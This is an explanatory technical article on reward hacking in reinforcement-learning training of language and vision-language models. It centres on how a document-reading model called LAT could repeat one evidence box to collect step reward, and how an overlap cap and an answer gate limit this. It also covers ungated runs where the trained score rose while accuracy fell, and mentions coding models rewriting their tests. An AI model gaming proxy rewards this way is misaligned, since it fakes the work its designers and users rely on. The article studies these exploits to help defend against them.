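# Reward hacking by repeated outputs in composite rule-based rewards, and the constraints used to block it

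## Composite rewards, rules and reinforcement learning

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a model a high score in training without doing what the score's designers wanted. It is an old problem in reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program tries something, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself towards whatever earned higher rewards. For language models, designers often build the reward from several smaller scores, such as one for a correct answer, one for a valid format and one for the intermediate steps of reasoning. Such a composite reward can make a high total easy to earn without doing the intended work. If one safe output is enough to earn the step score, a model may learn to repeat that output and skip the steps.

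### From scores to a changed model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token. A vision-language model works the same way but takes images as well as text as input. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes the process as a loop. The training program draws a batch of prompts, and the current model writes several complete outputs, called rollouts, for each one. A reward function assigns each rollout a number. The program then raises the probability of the tokens in rollouts that did better than expected and lowers it for the tokens in the rest. The updated model writes the rollouts for the next batch.

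A cap limits how much the model changes in each round. For every token, the program compares the probability under the updated model with the probability under the model that generated the rollout, and it typically stops pushing the two further apart once they differ by about 20%. Training usually also includes a mild penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

This loop never gives the model a correct solution, so the method can only amplify what the model already does some of the time. In Verma's first serious run, the task was too hard, so no attempt passed the check and the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. The same limit presumably applies to shortcuts, so a trick has to turn up by chance in some rollout before training can make it more common.

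### Grading a rollout against its group

"Better than expected" needs a definition. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network to predict the reward and measures each rollout against the prediction. That second network is usually about as large as the model itself. The Chinese company DeepSeek got rid of it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. Each rollout gets an advantage:

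advantage = (reward of the rollout − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

A positive advantage makes the rollout's tokens more likely, a negative one makes them less likely.

Verma's example is a maths question that a model answers four times, twice correctly, for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the squared distances are all 0.25, their average is 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.5. A correct rollout therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1 and a wrong one has −1. (Some programs divide the sum of squared distances by three instead of four, which gives ±0.87. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention, along with group size and the diversity of the rewards, among the things that affect the estimate.)

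Three variations on the same group show what the formula responds to:

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| 2, 1, 1, 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.025 | 0.043 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

In the second row, every rollout has earned an extra point, perhaps for correct formatting, and the advantages haven't changed, because only differences within the group count. In the third row, every rollout failed, so there is no spread and the update is zero. (Programs guard against dividing by zero here.) The last row matters most for composite rewards. One rollout earned a tenth of a point, and its advantage is +1.73, larger than that of a fully correct answer in the first row, because dividing by the spread magnifies small differences.

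Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this stretching as a bias of the method, because it favours questions on which the rollouts vary little. If one of sixteen rollouts is correct, it gets an advantage of 3.87, whereas if eight are correct, each of them gets 1. Some later variants drop the division. The lone tenth of a point would then give an advantage of 0.075, much closer to what its designer probably intended.

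### Why designers pay for steps

The simplest reward depends only on the result, and it can be effective. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a reward that checked only the final answer and the format, using sixteen rollouts per question. The model's score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. So a model can learn to reason without step rewards, at least if its base model is as strong as DeepSeek's.

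Scores for partial progress become attractive when successes are rare. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, a group of sixteen rollouts contains no success about 85% of the time, as in the third row of the table. An outcome reward is called sparse when this happens. Adding a score for partial progress allows two wrong attempts to receive different rewards.

An outcome reward also doesn't show which step helped. In the outcome version of GRPO, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. If a model reasons well for seven steps and makes a mistake on the eighth, training makes all eight less likely. If it guesses correctly after a page of nonsense, training reinforces the nonsense. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, distinguish outcome rewards from step rewards by timing. An outcome reward is zero at every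 token except the last, while a step reward is given at the end of each step.

*DeepSeekMath* had already compared the outcome and step versions. For the step version, DeepSeek used a process reward model, a separate trained model that scores each reasoning step. The program normalised those scores across the whole group, and each token's advantage was the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. In tests with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the step version did better than the outcome version on two benchmarks. However, scoring each step also gives the model more to exploit. Verma, who recommends partial credit as the first fix for a stalled run, warns that a reward with a range can be gamed in more ways than a plain right-or-wrong reward.

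### The general form, and what makes a term a rule

Put together, a composite reward for a reasoning model usually looks like this:

R = w₁ · R(answer) + w₂ · R(format) + w₃ · R(step)

The designer chooses the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ according to how much each part matters. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning symbolic music into programs, gives the same formula for any number of terms. R1-Zero's reward had two equally weighted terms. Terms can also be negative. In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025) trained a model on medical multiple-choice questions. They rewarded the right answer and subtracted two weighted penalties, one for giving the answer where the reasoning should be and one for writing too much before the reasoning section begins.

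The weights in a composite reward give the designer less control than they appear to. *Decomposer* points out that because GRPO normalises the total reward, the terms that vary most within a group have the most influence on the update, whatever weights the designer intended. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) add in *GDPO* that when one objective is much easier than the rest, the model often pursues it regardless of the weights. They also show that normalising the total loses information. With two rollouts and two rewards worth one point each, GRPO returns advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, although the better rollout met one goal in the first case and both in the second. They instead normalise each reward separately before adding, and they report better results on tool use, mathematics and coding. In a chapter titled "The Per-Channel Idea That Failed",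 Verma reports less success with this method.

A reward term is rule-based if a fixed procedure computes it, such as comparing the final answer with a stored one, running a program against test cases, or checking that the output has its sections in the right order. The alternative is a reward model, a network trained on examples to predict what people would prefer or which steps are sound. DeepSeek avoided reward models for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks because it had seen them lead to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes a lot of compute.

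The definition's boundary is blurry because a fixed procedure may call a neural network whose weights never change. Bin Tarek and Beheshti's first penalty, for example, uses a pre-trained text encoder to convert the model's reasoning into a list of numbers. The program compares that list with the lists for phrases such as "the correct answer is" and applies the penalty if the highest similarity exceeds a threshold. This counts as a rule because nothing in the procedure learns during training, but the encoder's errors still carry over into the penalty.

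Pan and colleagues rate the hacking risk of rule-based rewards as low, arguing that verifiable signals are hard to exploit. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) object that verifiable signals are narrow, because a check on the final answer leaves the model free to guess and invent the reasoning afterwards. Both seem right, but about different terms of a composite reward. A wrong number is unlikely to pass an exact check, whereas a rule that scores steps usually measures a proxy for a good step, so the low rating does not obviously apply to it.

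### Boxes, overlap and similarity

Models that read pages or pictures need a different kind of step score, because a step may consist of marking a region with a bounding box, a rectangle defined by two opposite corners. A region of a page that supports a step is called an evidence region.

Programs compare two boxes using intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Identical boxes score 1, and boxes that do not overlap score 0. Suppose one box is a square 10 units on a side and the other is the same square moved 5 units to the right. They share 50 square units and together cover 100 + 100 − 50 = 150, so their IoU is 50 ÷ 150, or about 0.33, even though half of each box overlaps the other.

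IoU requires a reference box, which intermediate steps often lack because drawing one for every step is slow and costly. Designers can instead test whether the contents of the box fit the sentence they are supposed to support. The program crops the region from the page image and passes the crop and the sentence through an encoder, which turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that related images and texts tend to point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures the angle between the two vectors on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means the same direction. It is calculated by multiplying the vectors entry by entry, adding up the products and dividing by the lengths of both vectors. For the toy vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), that is (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Look as You Think*, use this score in the reward for LAT, a document-reading model.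 A high score means that the encoder's vectors for the crop and the sentence point in similar directions, but it does not show that the crop proves the sentence.

### Reward hacking and its relatives

Many researchers use "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" interchangeably. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) traces "specification gaming" to Krakovna and colleagues, who use it for behaviour that satisfies the literal objective but not its purpose. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for exploits a model learns during training and "specification gaming" for exploits once the model is in use. This distinction does not matter for behaviour that arises in training.

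Wang and colleagues use a stricter definition, which distinguishes the true objective from the proxy, the score used in training. Reward hacking occurs when optimisation moves a model towards outputs that raise the proxy and damage the true objective. A model's answers might stay correct while its steps become empty. That loses a good deal if readers are supposed to check the answer by following the steps, but nothing if the designer only wanted answers. One must therefore say what the step score was for before calling the behaviour hacking in this strict sense.

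The same survey sorts reward hacking into four levels by what the model exploits:

- Feature level: surface traits that go along with high scores, such as length, flattery or tidy formatting.
- Representation level: shortcuts that satisfy the check while skipping the work, such as invented reasoning behind a correct answer.
- Evaluator level: weaknesses of the judge itself, for example wording that triggers its approval.
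- Environment level: the machinery around the task, as when a coding model rewrites the tests it has to pass.

Repetition spans the first two levels rather than having its own, because the repeated item is a surface trait but the harm comes from the skipped work. Pan and colleagues instead classify reward hacking by cause and identify five kinds of bias. One of these arises when step scores are added together, so a few high scores can make up for a wrong step. They list meaningless repetition among the common forms of reward hacking but also give it no separate category.

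Repetition is easy to confuse with related forms of reward hacking. Padding exploits a reward that grows with length. Padded text often contains repeated sentences, but any filler would work, whereas repetition in the narrower sense exploits a rule that rewards the same item again or accepts it where a new one should be. A model that lists every possible answer gives items that are all different, and exploits a check that accepts the right answer without penalizing the wrong ones around it. A model that points at regions can also enlarge a single box until it is bound to contain the evidence, a shortcut Wang and colleagues give as their example for multimodal models. These differences matter for the choice of remedy. A length limit hardly affects a model that repeats one short item in each slot the format provides. Requiring variety does affect such a model, but it also increases the incentive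 to list every possible answer.

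## Repeated evidence boxes in a document-reading model

LAT (Look As You Think) is a vision-language model that answers questions about document pages and draws a box around the evidence for each step of its reasoning. Liu and colleagues trained it on a composite reward of four rule-based terms, one of which scores those boxes. A model can pass the main test behind that score by repeating one good box at every step. To discourage this, they added a second test that withholds part of the reward when two boxes overlap too much. Their paper gives the full formula and thresholds, so the effect of the second test is easy to calculate.

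### Answers with a trail of boxes

A search program picks out pages that may contain the answer to a user's question, and the model receives those pages as images. *VISA* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) defined the task as producing an answer, the identifier of the page it came from, and one bounding box around the content that supports it. The box lets the user check the answer without reading the whole page.

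Liu and colleagues object that one box at the end doesn't show how the model reached its answer. A person looking for a number in a paper usually finds the right section, then the table, then the cell, and Liu and colleagues wanted a model to leave a similar record. LAT therefore writes a series of reasoning steps and attaches a page number and a box to each step that refers to something on the page. Steps that only calculate or conclude need no box. LAT then gives its answer with a final box, chosen from those it has already cited. They call this record a chain of evidence.

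In one of the paper's examples, the question is how many patients took part in a study. The model first cites a section heading, "Clinical characteristics", then the sentence below it, which introduces a table, and then the whole table. In the fourth step, it cites only the strip that lists 204 men and 27 women, about a twelfth of the table's area, and adds the two numbers to get 231. Someone who doubts the answer can follow the same steps in a few seconds.

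### A few hundred examples, then reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. It answers questions about pages fairly well, but when asked for both an answer and a box without further training, it found the right region less than 6% of the time in every test. Reinforcement learning would have had few correct boxes to reinforce, so they first trained the model to imitate examples.

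In the first stage, they took 1,000 questions from each of the three *VISA* datasets, which cover Wikipedia pages, scientific papers and educational web pages. They gave two worked examples to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model than Qwen, and had it write chains of evidence for the questions. They discarded a chain if its answer contained less than 80% of the words in the reference answer, and they corrected misplaced boxes by hand. This left 643 chains for questions about a single page and 942 for questions about several pages. They then fine-tuned Qwen to reproduce the chains.

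The second stage used GRPO, with eight rollouts per question for papers and six for Wikipedia. It used only about 5% of the available questions, for example 4,676 on single Wikipedia pages, and the model saw each one once. Each question has a reference answer and a reference box for that answer, but no boxes for the intermediate steps. The multi-page version started from the trained single-page version and went through both stages again. The published code builds on VLM-R1, an earlier system for training vision-language models in this way.

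The model learns to search from coarse to fine almost entirely in the first stage. The prompt for Gemini specified reasoning that moves from the whole to the details, while LAT's own prompt specifies only a box around each element the model identifies. The model therefore keeps this habit in the second stage only if the reward supports it.

### The four reward terms

The total is a plain sum with equal weights:

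R = R_acc + R_step + R_ground + R_format

The format term is +1 if the reasoning and the answer are each inside the required tags and −1 otherwise. The grounding term R_ground is 1 if the final box is on the correct page and has an IoU above 0.5 with the reference box, and 0 otherwise.

The accuracy term R_acc is the average of two numbers. The first is 1 if the model's answer contains the reference answer or the reverse, and 0 otherwise. The second is recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer. If the reference is "pregnant women in Latin America", the answer "women in Latin America" scores (1 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 0.9, because the reference contains it and it has four of the reference's five words. "Latin American women" scores (0 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.2, because neither answer contains the other and they share two words. Liu and colleagues included recall to make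 the reward less sparse by giving near misses some credit.

The step reward uses two measurements of the whole chain:

S = the lowest cosine similarity between any step's sentence and the region it cites

I = the highest IoU between any two boxes in the reasoning steps

R_step = ½ · [S ≥ 0.3] + ½ · [I ≤ 0.5] if R_acc ≥ 0.4, and 0 otherwise

Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 if it doesn't. The first condition is the similarity test, which uses ColQwen2, a frozen encoder built for searching document images. The second is the overlap cap, and the requirement on R_acc is the gate. A perfect output earns one point from each term, for a total of 4.

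### Where the thresholds came from

Liu and colleagues set the similarity threshold at 0.3, slightly above the lowest similarity they measured in the hand-corrected chains from the first stage. Training with a threshold of 0.5 made both answer accuracy and the final box worse and didn't improve the step score, because too few rollouts passed the stricter test for the model to learn from. Giving every rollout the same step credit also did worse than the 0.3 threshold. Credit that is the same for every rollout in a group has no effect in GRPO, so this version amounts to having no step reward.

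The cap of 0.5 seems to come from the convention that a predicted box matches a reference box if their IoU is above 0.5. By the same standard, two of the model's own boxes with an IoU above 0.5 can reasonably count as the same region. The paper reports no experiments with other values. It describes boxes that pass the cap as non-overlapping, but two boxes of equal size with an IoU of 0.5 share two thirds of their area.

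After manually checking sample answers, Liu and colleagues judged that an answer needs about 80% of the reference's words to keep its meaning. Without a containment match, 80% recall gives an R_acc of (0 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 0.4, which is the gate's threshold. However, a containment match alone gives an R_acc of at least 0.5, so an answer with one always passes the gate, however little of the reference it includes. The test for a "correct" answer in LAT's training is therefore fairly loose. If the reference is "24,000" and the model writes "24", the published formula still gives the step reward.

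### One box for every step

In another of their examples, the question is the estimated number of cases of group B streptococcal disease in Latin America. The first step cites a whole chart, 500 units wide and 270 high. The second cites the caption underneath. The third cites the section of a pie chart labelled "Latin America", a box of only 76 by 39 units that contains the number 24,000. The final answer cites the whole chart again.

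Suppose the model cites the whole chart at all three steps. Every sentence is about that chart, so the crop will probably reach 0.3 similarity with each one. The answer is still right, the format still valid, and the final box unchanged. If the step reward were only the similarity test, this output would earn the full 4 points, the same as the careful search. The reader would see the same large box three times and have to find the number without help.

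Repeating a box is also safer than choosing new ones. Because S is a minimum, each new region is another chance for it to fall below 0.3, and a small crop with one number in it may not look much like the sentence about it. The model also writes the sentences, so once it has a region that passes, it can keep writing sentences that suit that region.

The overlap cap catches this, since two identical boxes have an IoU of 1. It doesn't affect the original chain. When one box lies inside another, their IoU is the smaller area divided by the larger. The pie-chart box covers 2,964 square units and the whole chart 135,000, for an IoU of 0.02. In the example about patients, the table and the strip inside it have an IoU of 0.08. A model can zoom in any number of times, provided that each new box covers no more than half the area of the last. The cap has to ignore the final answer's box, because that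 box is always a copy of an earlier one and would push I to 1 in every output.

The cap doesn't constrain the order of the boxes, though. A chain that begins with a table cell and ends with the whole page satisfies it, as does one that jumps between unrelated paragraphs. Liu and colleagues wanted the search to narrow down, but the property they could easily measure was whether the boxes differ.

### Four rollouts, with and without the cap

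Four invented rollouts show how much difference the cap makes. Three answer correctly and choose the right final box. The fourth gets both wrong and earns only the format point. The gate applies throughout, and the advantages follow the usual GRPO formula.

| Rollout | Total with similarity test only | Advantage | Total with the cap added | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, distinct boxes that all match their sentences | 4 | +0.82 | 4 | +0.85 |
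| B: correct, one matching box repeated | 4 | +0.82 | 3.5 | +0.43 |
| C: wrong, one box repeated | 1 | −1.63 | 1 | −1.71 |
| D: correct, distinct boxes, one below the similarity threshold | 3 | 0 | 3.5 | +0.43 |

With the similarity test alone, the step reward is 1 or 0. The mean total reward is 3, and the four rollouts differ from it by 1, 1, −2 and 0. The squares of these differences average 1.5, so the standard deviation is about 1.22. The first two rollouts each have an advantage of 1 ÷ 1.22 ≈ +0.82, so training reinforces searching and repeating equally.

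Adding the cap splits the step reward into two halves. The repeating rollout keeps the half for similarity and loses the half for overlap. The mean happens to stay at 3, the distances from it become 1, 0.5, −2 and 0.5, and the standard deviation falls to about 1.17. Repetition now has half the advantage of a proper search, but that advantage is still positive, so the update makes repetition more likely. The wrong answer loses far more reward than the repeated box does, and this pulls the group's average below the repeating rollout's reward.

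If a second copy of rollout A replaces the incorrect rollout C, every answer is correct and the totals are 4, 3.5, 4 and 3.5. The mean is 3.75 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the rollouts that repeat a box have an advantage of −1. The cap should therefore work best on questions the model already answers reliably. After the first stage, LAT answered 67% of single-page Wikipedia questions correctly and 45% of those about single pages of papers, so groups with both right and wrong answers were probably common, at least early on. If every rollout in a group repeats its box, they all lose the same half point and the cap has no effect. The cap relies on the first stage having taught the model to produce some chains with distinct boxes.

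The cap also rewards some irrelevant boxes that earned nothing before. Rollout D, whose region didn't match its sentence, received no step credit under the similarity test alone, but receives half a point with the cap. A correct answer whose intermediate boxes are all irrelevant also receives half a point, as long as the boxes are in different places. Repeating one relevant box therefore earns the same step credit as scattering several irrelevant ones. If Liu and colleagues had multiplied the two conditions instead of adding them, neither would earn step credit, but the reward would be sparser.

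### Single boxes and separate pages

The published formula doesn't cover two situations. The first is a chain with a single box, because I is the highest IoU between two different boxes and there is no second box to compare. If the training program treats the overlap as zero, which is the natural choice, a chain with one matching box earns the full step reward. None of the four terms sets a minimum number of steps, so a model that lost half a point for citing a chart three times could recover it by citing the chart once. That output would be less misleading, but it would still lack the trail of evidence.

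The other case is a pair of boxes on different pages. The grounding term requires the right page, but the formula for I compares coordinates and not page numbers. Read literally, the formula would treat the top-left corners of pages 1 and 3 as the same region, and it would penalise a model for comparing two tables that sit in the same position on different pages. If the program counts any two boxes on different pages as distinct, the cap is easier to satisfy in multi-page questions, because the model can point at irrelevant pages.

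### Results and ablations

Liu and colleagues tested LAT on 3,000 questions about Wikipedia pages and 2,160 about papers. Each test has a single-page version, which supplies only the page with the answer, and a multi-page version, which supplies three pages. In about a fifth of the multi-page cases, none of the pages contains the answer. The researchers report three percentages: the share of answers that match the reference under the containment rule, the share of final boxes whose IoU with the reference is above 0.5, and a step score for the intermediate boxes.

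LAT gained an average of 8 points in answer accuracy and 47 in final-box accuracy over the untrained model, counting the better of two LAT versions in each test. In a more demanding comparison, with a model that Ma and colleagues trained on the full datasets without reasoning steps, LAT found the right final box far more often on single Wikipedia pages (53.7% against 28.3%) but less often on single pages of papers (49.9% against 62.2%). The skill doesn't transfer well between the two kinds of page. After training on Wikipedia alone, LAT found the right region on single pages of papers only 10.4% of the time.

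The ablations retrain the model with parts of the reward removed. Each table cell lists answer accuracy, final-box accuracy and step score, in that order.

| Training | Wikipedia, one page | Wikipedia, several pages | Papers, one page | Papers, several pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4 / 2.2 / 13.9 | 54.9 / 11.0 / 12.5 | 36.9 / 3.8 / 12.4 | 39.6 / 16.2 / 29.5 |
| First stage only | 67.1 / 25.6 / 32.8 | 59.4 / 27.8 / 44.0 | 44.7 / 27.0 / 13.0 | 46.5 / 36.3 / 28.2 |
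| Full LAT | 73.6 / 53.7 / 64.6 | 64.5 / 38.0 / 71.8 | 45.4 / 49.9 / 35.5 | 51.2 / 46.9 / 46.3 |
| Without R_step | 73.1 / 49.8 / 43.8 | 61.8 / 35.0 / 48.0 | 45.0 / 45.7 / 24.1 | 49.0 / 44.8 / 40.5 |
| Without R_acc and R_ground | 72.7 / 30.4 / 59.8 | 59.0 / 31.8 / 67.1 | 44.9 / 28.7 / 44.2 | 50.7 / 41.3 / 54.7 |
| Without R_acc, R_ground or the gate | 67.0 / 28.9 / 56.0 | 31.7 / 22.5 / 81.7 | 45.0 / 22.6 / 60.7 | 37.6 / 30.3 / 63.2 |

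No row removes only the overlap cap, so the table doesn't measure the exploit directly. Liu and colleagues write that without the cap, the model "tends to reuse large and redundant regions across reasoning steps." This observation from training is some evidence of the exploit, but they don't report how often the model repeated itself, how much the cap reduced the repetition, or whether the answers got worse. The word "large" also suggests that repetition occurred together with the enlarged-box shortcut.

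Removing the whole step reward lowers the step score by about 15 points on average, but Liu and colleagues computed that score with the step-reward function itself, using the same encoder and the same threshold of 0.3. A model trained on a score will normally do better on it, whether or not its evidence has improved. Two more independent measures also fall without the step reward, answer accuracy by 0.4 to 2.7 points and final-box accuracy by 2.1 to 4.2. All eight changes are decreases, so the step reward probably helps a little. But with 3,000 questions and an accuracy near 73%, the standard error is about 0.8 points, so a difference of half a point could easily be chance. Liu and colleagues also used one fixed random seed for training, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

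Two other results cast doubt on the step score as a measure of evidence, because they show that it can change almost independently of whether the model finds the evidence. Without the first stage, reinforcement learning on single pages of papers still reached a step score of 33.4, close to the full system's 35.5, although the model found the right final box only about half as often (24.1% against 49.9%). The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, without any training on the task, had a step score of 0.16% on single Wikipedia pages, compared with 13.9% for the smaller version, but it located the final evidence more often (9.3% against 2.2%). Perhaps the larger model rarely attached boxes to its steps in the expected way.

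### What happened without the gate

In the last two rows of the table, the model receives no direct reward for a right answer or a right final box. The rows differ only in whether the step reward depends on the answer. In the upper row, the gate makes it do so. In the lower row, the model can earn the step reward whatever it answers, and nothing in the total reward depends on the question.

On multi-page Wikipedia questions, removing the gate raised the step score from 67.1 to 81.7, the highest in the table, but lowered answer accuracy from 59.0% to 31.7% and final-box accuracy from 31.8% to 22.5%. The untrained model had answered 54.9% correctly, so training without the gate made the model much worse at the task while the score it was trained on kept rising. This fits even the strict definition of reward hacking.

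Multi-page questions about papers show the same pattern on a smaller scale. The step score rose from 54.7 to 63.2, while answer accuracy fell from 50.7% to 37.6% and final-box accuracy from 41.3% to 30.3%.

The single-page results are weaker. For papers, the step score rose from 44.2 to 60.7 and final-box accuracy fell from 28.7% to 22.6%, but answer accuracy barely changed (44.9% and 45.0%). Wikipedia shows no sign of a trade-off, since all three measures fell: answer accuracy from 72.7% to 67.0%, final-box accuracy from 30.4% to 28.9%, and the step score from 59.8 to 56.0. The drop in the step score is odd because the ungated run was training on little else, and one seed per run isn't enough to tell a real effect from an unlucky run. A single page may also leave less room for the exploit, because the model can't describe something on a different page.

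Unanswerable questions may account for some of the damage in the multi-page tests. A model rewarded for boxes that match sentences gains little from the correct response to these questions, "No answer", so it may have learned to cite something regardless. Liu and colleagues count 578 such questions in the Wikipedia test and 425 in the test on papers. If these count towards answer accuracy, getting them all wrong would lower it by at most 19 points on Wikipedia and 20 on papers. That could explain the whole 13-point fall on papers but not the 27-point fall on Wikipedia, where the model must also have missed many more answerable questions.

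These results are better evidence about the gate than about repetition. The overlap cap still applied in the ungated run, so repeating one box would have forfeited half of the step reward. The model presumably did something else, such as picking regions that are easy to describe. The evaluation can't show whether it repeated boxes. The reported step score clearly leaves out the gate, which requires a right answer, because 81.7% of outputs could hardly pass it when only 31.7% of the answers match. It is unclear whether the score also leaves out the overlap cap, since the paper mentions only the similarity threshold. If it does, a chain that repeats one box throughout could get a perfect score.

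### Three pages and one hop

LAT's tests are easier than ordinary document work in two respects, the first of which is length. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) point out in *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* that researchers have trained and tested LAT and similar systems on only a few candidate pages at a time. Liu et al. gave six open models whole documents, with a median length of 34 pages, and asked for answers with box coordinates. The six had no special training for the task, and LAT wasn't among them. None of the models found more than 8.1% of the necessary evidence, and between 82% and 97% of their correct answers lacked adequate support.

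This matters for a gate like LAT's, which credits the steps based on the answer. If most correct answers cite the wrong region, the gate lets through many chains with bad evidence, and the similarity test and the cap have to do the remaining filtering. LAT's grounding term adds some protection, but it checks only the final box.

The other respect is the structure of the questions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence in their data is mostly single-hop, meaning that one region is enough to answer the question. For such a question, a model that cites the right paragraph three times has cited the right evidence. It hasn't shown how it found the paragraph, which was the point of LAT, but a user who only wants to check the answer loses very little. The reference data also can't show that any intermediate box was wrong, because each question has only one reference box.

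Questions that combine facts from several documents would make repetition easier to detect and more harmful. *Chain of Evidence* (2026), a separate paper that shares the name, evaluates models on such questions. At each hop, the model must choose the right document and draw a box that either has an IoU of at least 0.3 with the reference box or has its centre inside it. A model that cited the same box at every hop would fail at the first hop that required a different document.

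## The arithmetic and theory of why repetition pays

A step reward has to combine several scores into one number. LAT takes the lowest score, but a designer could also add or average them. The choice determines whether a model gains reward by repeating a region, and whether it gains more with every repeat.

### One search against one repeated region

Suppose a model supports its answer in one rollout by citing three different regions of a page, with similarity scores of 0.45, 0.38 and 0.28. In another rollout, it cites the first region three times, each time with a sentence that matches the region, and scores 0.45 at every step. The table compares these rollouts under four rules, along with one that cites the first region ten times and one that cites it once.

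| Rule | Three distinct regions | First region three times | First region ten times | First region once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.11 | 1.35 | 4.50 | 0.45 |
| Mean | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Minimum | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Sum, counting each region once | 1.11 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Under a plain sum, every copy adds 0.45, so only the output's length limits the total. Repeating even the weakest region raises the reward, with four copies adding up to 1.12. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) describe the general problem in *Stop Summation*. The range of a sum grows with the number of steps, while a minimum stays within the range of a single score, so they train with a form of the minimum. Pan and colleagues explain that two other corrections, Clip and Delta, limit the step scores or their changes between steps.

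The mean and the minimum don't grow with chain length. Repetition beats the search under these rules because it avoids the two weaker regions, but citing the best region once also avoids them. A designer who uses either rule should therefore expect very short chains as well as repetitive ones. For repetition to occur, something else has to keep the model writing several steps, such as a format with a fixed number of slots or, in LAT, a habit from the first stage of training. In LAT, the region that scores 0.28 would also fall just below the threshold, so the search would lose its similarity credit.

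A model can learn to repeat itself gradually. If it replaces only the weakest region with a second copy of the best, the sum rises from 1.11 to 1.28, the mean from 0.37 to 0.43 and the minimum from 0.28 to 0.38. Training can reinforce that small change before any rollout consists entirely of one repeated region.

Counting each region once reverses the ranking, because the second and third copies add nothing. But any new region with a positive score still adds to the total. The best region plus ten irrelevant ones that score 0.1 each would total 1.45, more than the three useful regions.

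GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the size of these gaps has little effect on the advantage. If three rollouts search, one repeats and nothing else differs, the repeating rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 under the sum, the mean and the minimum, and −1.73 if the program counts each region once.

### Counting matched words in translations

Machine translation researchers dealt with the same problem in 2002. A simple way to score a translation is by its precision, the share of its words that appear in any of a set of human translations. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) gives an absurd example in which the machine outputs only the word "the", seven times. One of the human translations is "The cat is on the mat", which contains "the", so the precision is 7/7.

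BLEU, the metric they introduced, treats a word in the human translation as used up once it has been matched. For each word, the program counts

clipped count = min(count in the output, highest count in any one human translation)

The reference "The cat is on the mat" contains "the" twice, so the clipped count is 2 and the precision falls to 2/7. The denominator still includes all seven words of the output, so surplus copies lower the score. An output of just two "the"s would have a precision of 2/2. BLEU is therefore stricter than the count-once rule in the table, under which a surplus copy leaves the score unchanged. One-to-one matching of boxes applies the same idea to page regions, but like clipping, it needs a reference, and LAT has none for its intermediate steps.

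Clipping alone does not stop very short outputs from scoring well on BLEU. Papineni and colleagues show that the fragment "of the" has perfect precision for single words and word pairs against full-sentence human translations. They multiply the score by a brevity penalty, which is e^(1 − r/c) when the output's length c is no greater than the reference length r. They calculate the penalty over a whole test set, but for this fragment alone, with c = 2 and r = 16, it would be e^(−7), or about 0.0009.

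They also found a problem with applying recall, which LAT's accuracy term uses, to several references at once. If three people translate a sentence as "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", the output "I always invariably perpetually do" has higher recall than any of the three but is a worse translation. A rule against repetition has no effect on it, since all its words are different.

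### A bicycle and a boat that went in circles

The BLEU paper used the score to evaluate finished systems, not to train them. In reinforcement learning, a program searches for behaviour that raises its score, including behaviour that exploits flaws in the scoring rule. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for moving towards the goal but didn't punish it for moving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

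Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with four positions in a row and a goal at the end. Each move between positions loses 1 point, and the last move, to the goal, earns 100, so going straight there from the first position earns 100 − 3 = 97. If each forward move between positions also earns a bonus of 3, it gains 2 points overall, while a backward move still loses 1. The direct route now earns 106, but each detour forward and back adds another point.

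Raising the reward for the goal doesn't help, because the rider can make any number of detours and still collect it at the end. The bonus has to be small relative to the penalty for moving. If it were below 2, each detour would lower the total reward. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) suggest adjusting the scale of the rewards for problems of this kind, but call it tricky. In language-model training, an extra step usually carries no penalty, so any positive bonus for a repeated step raises the total reward.

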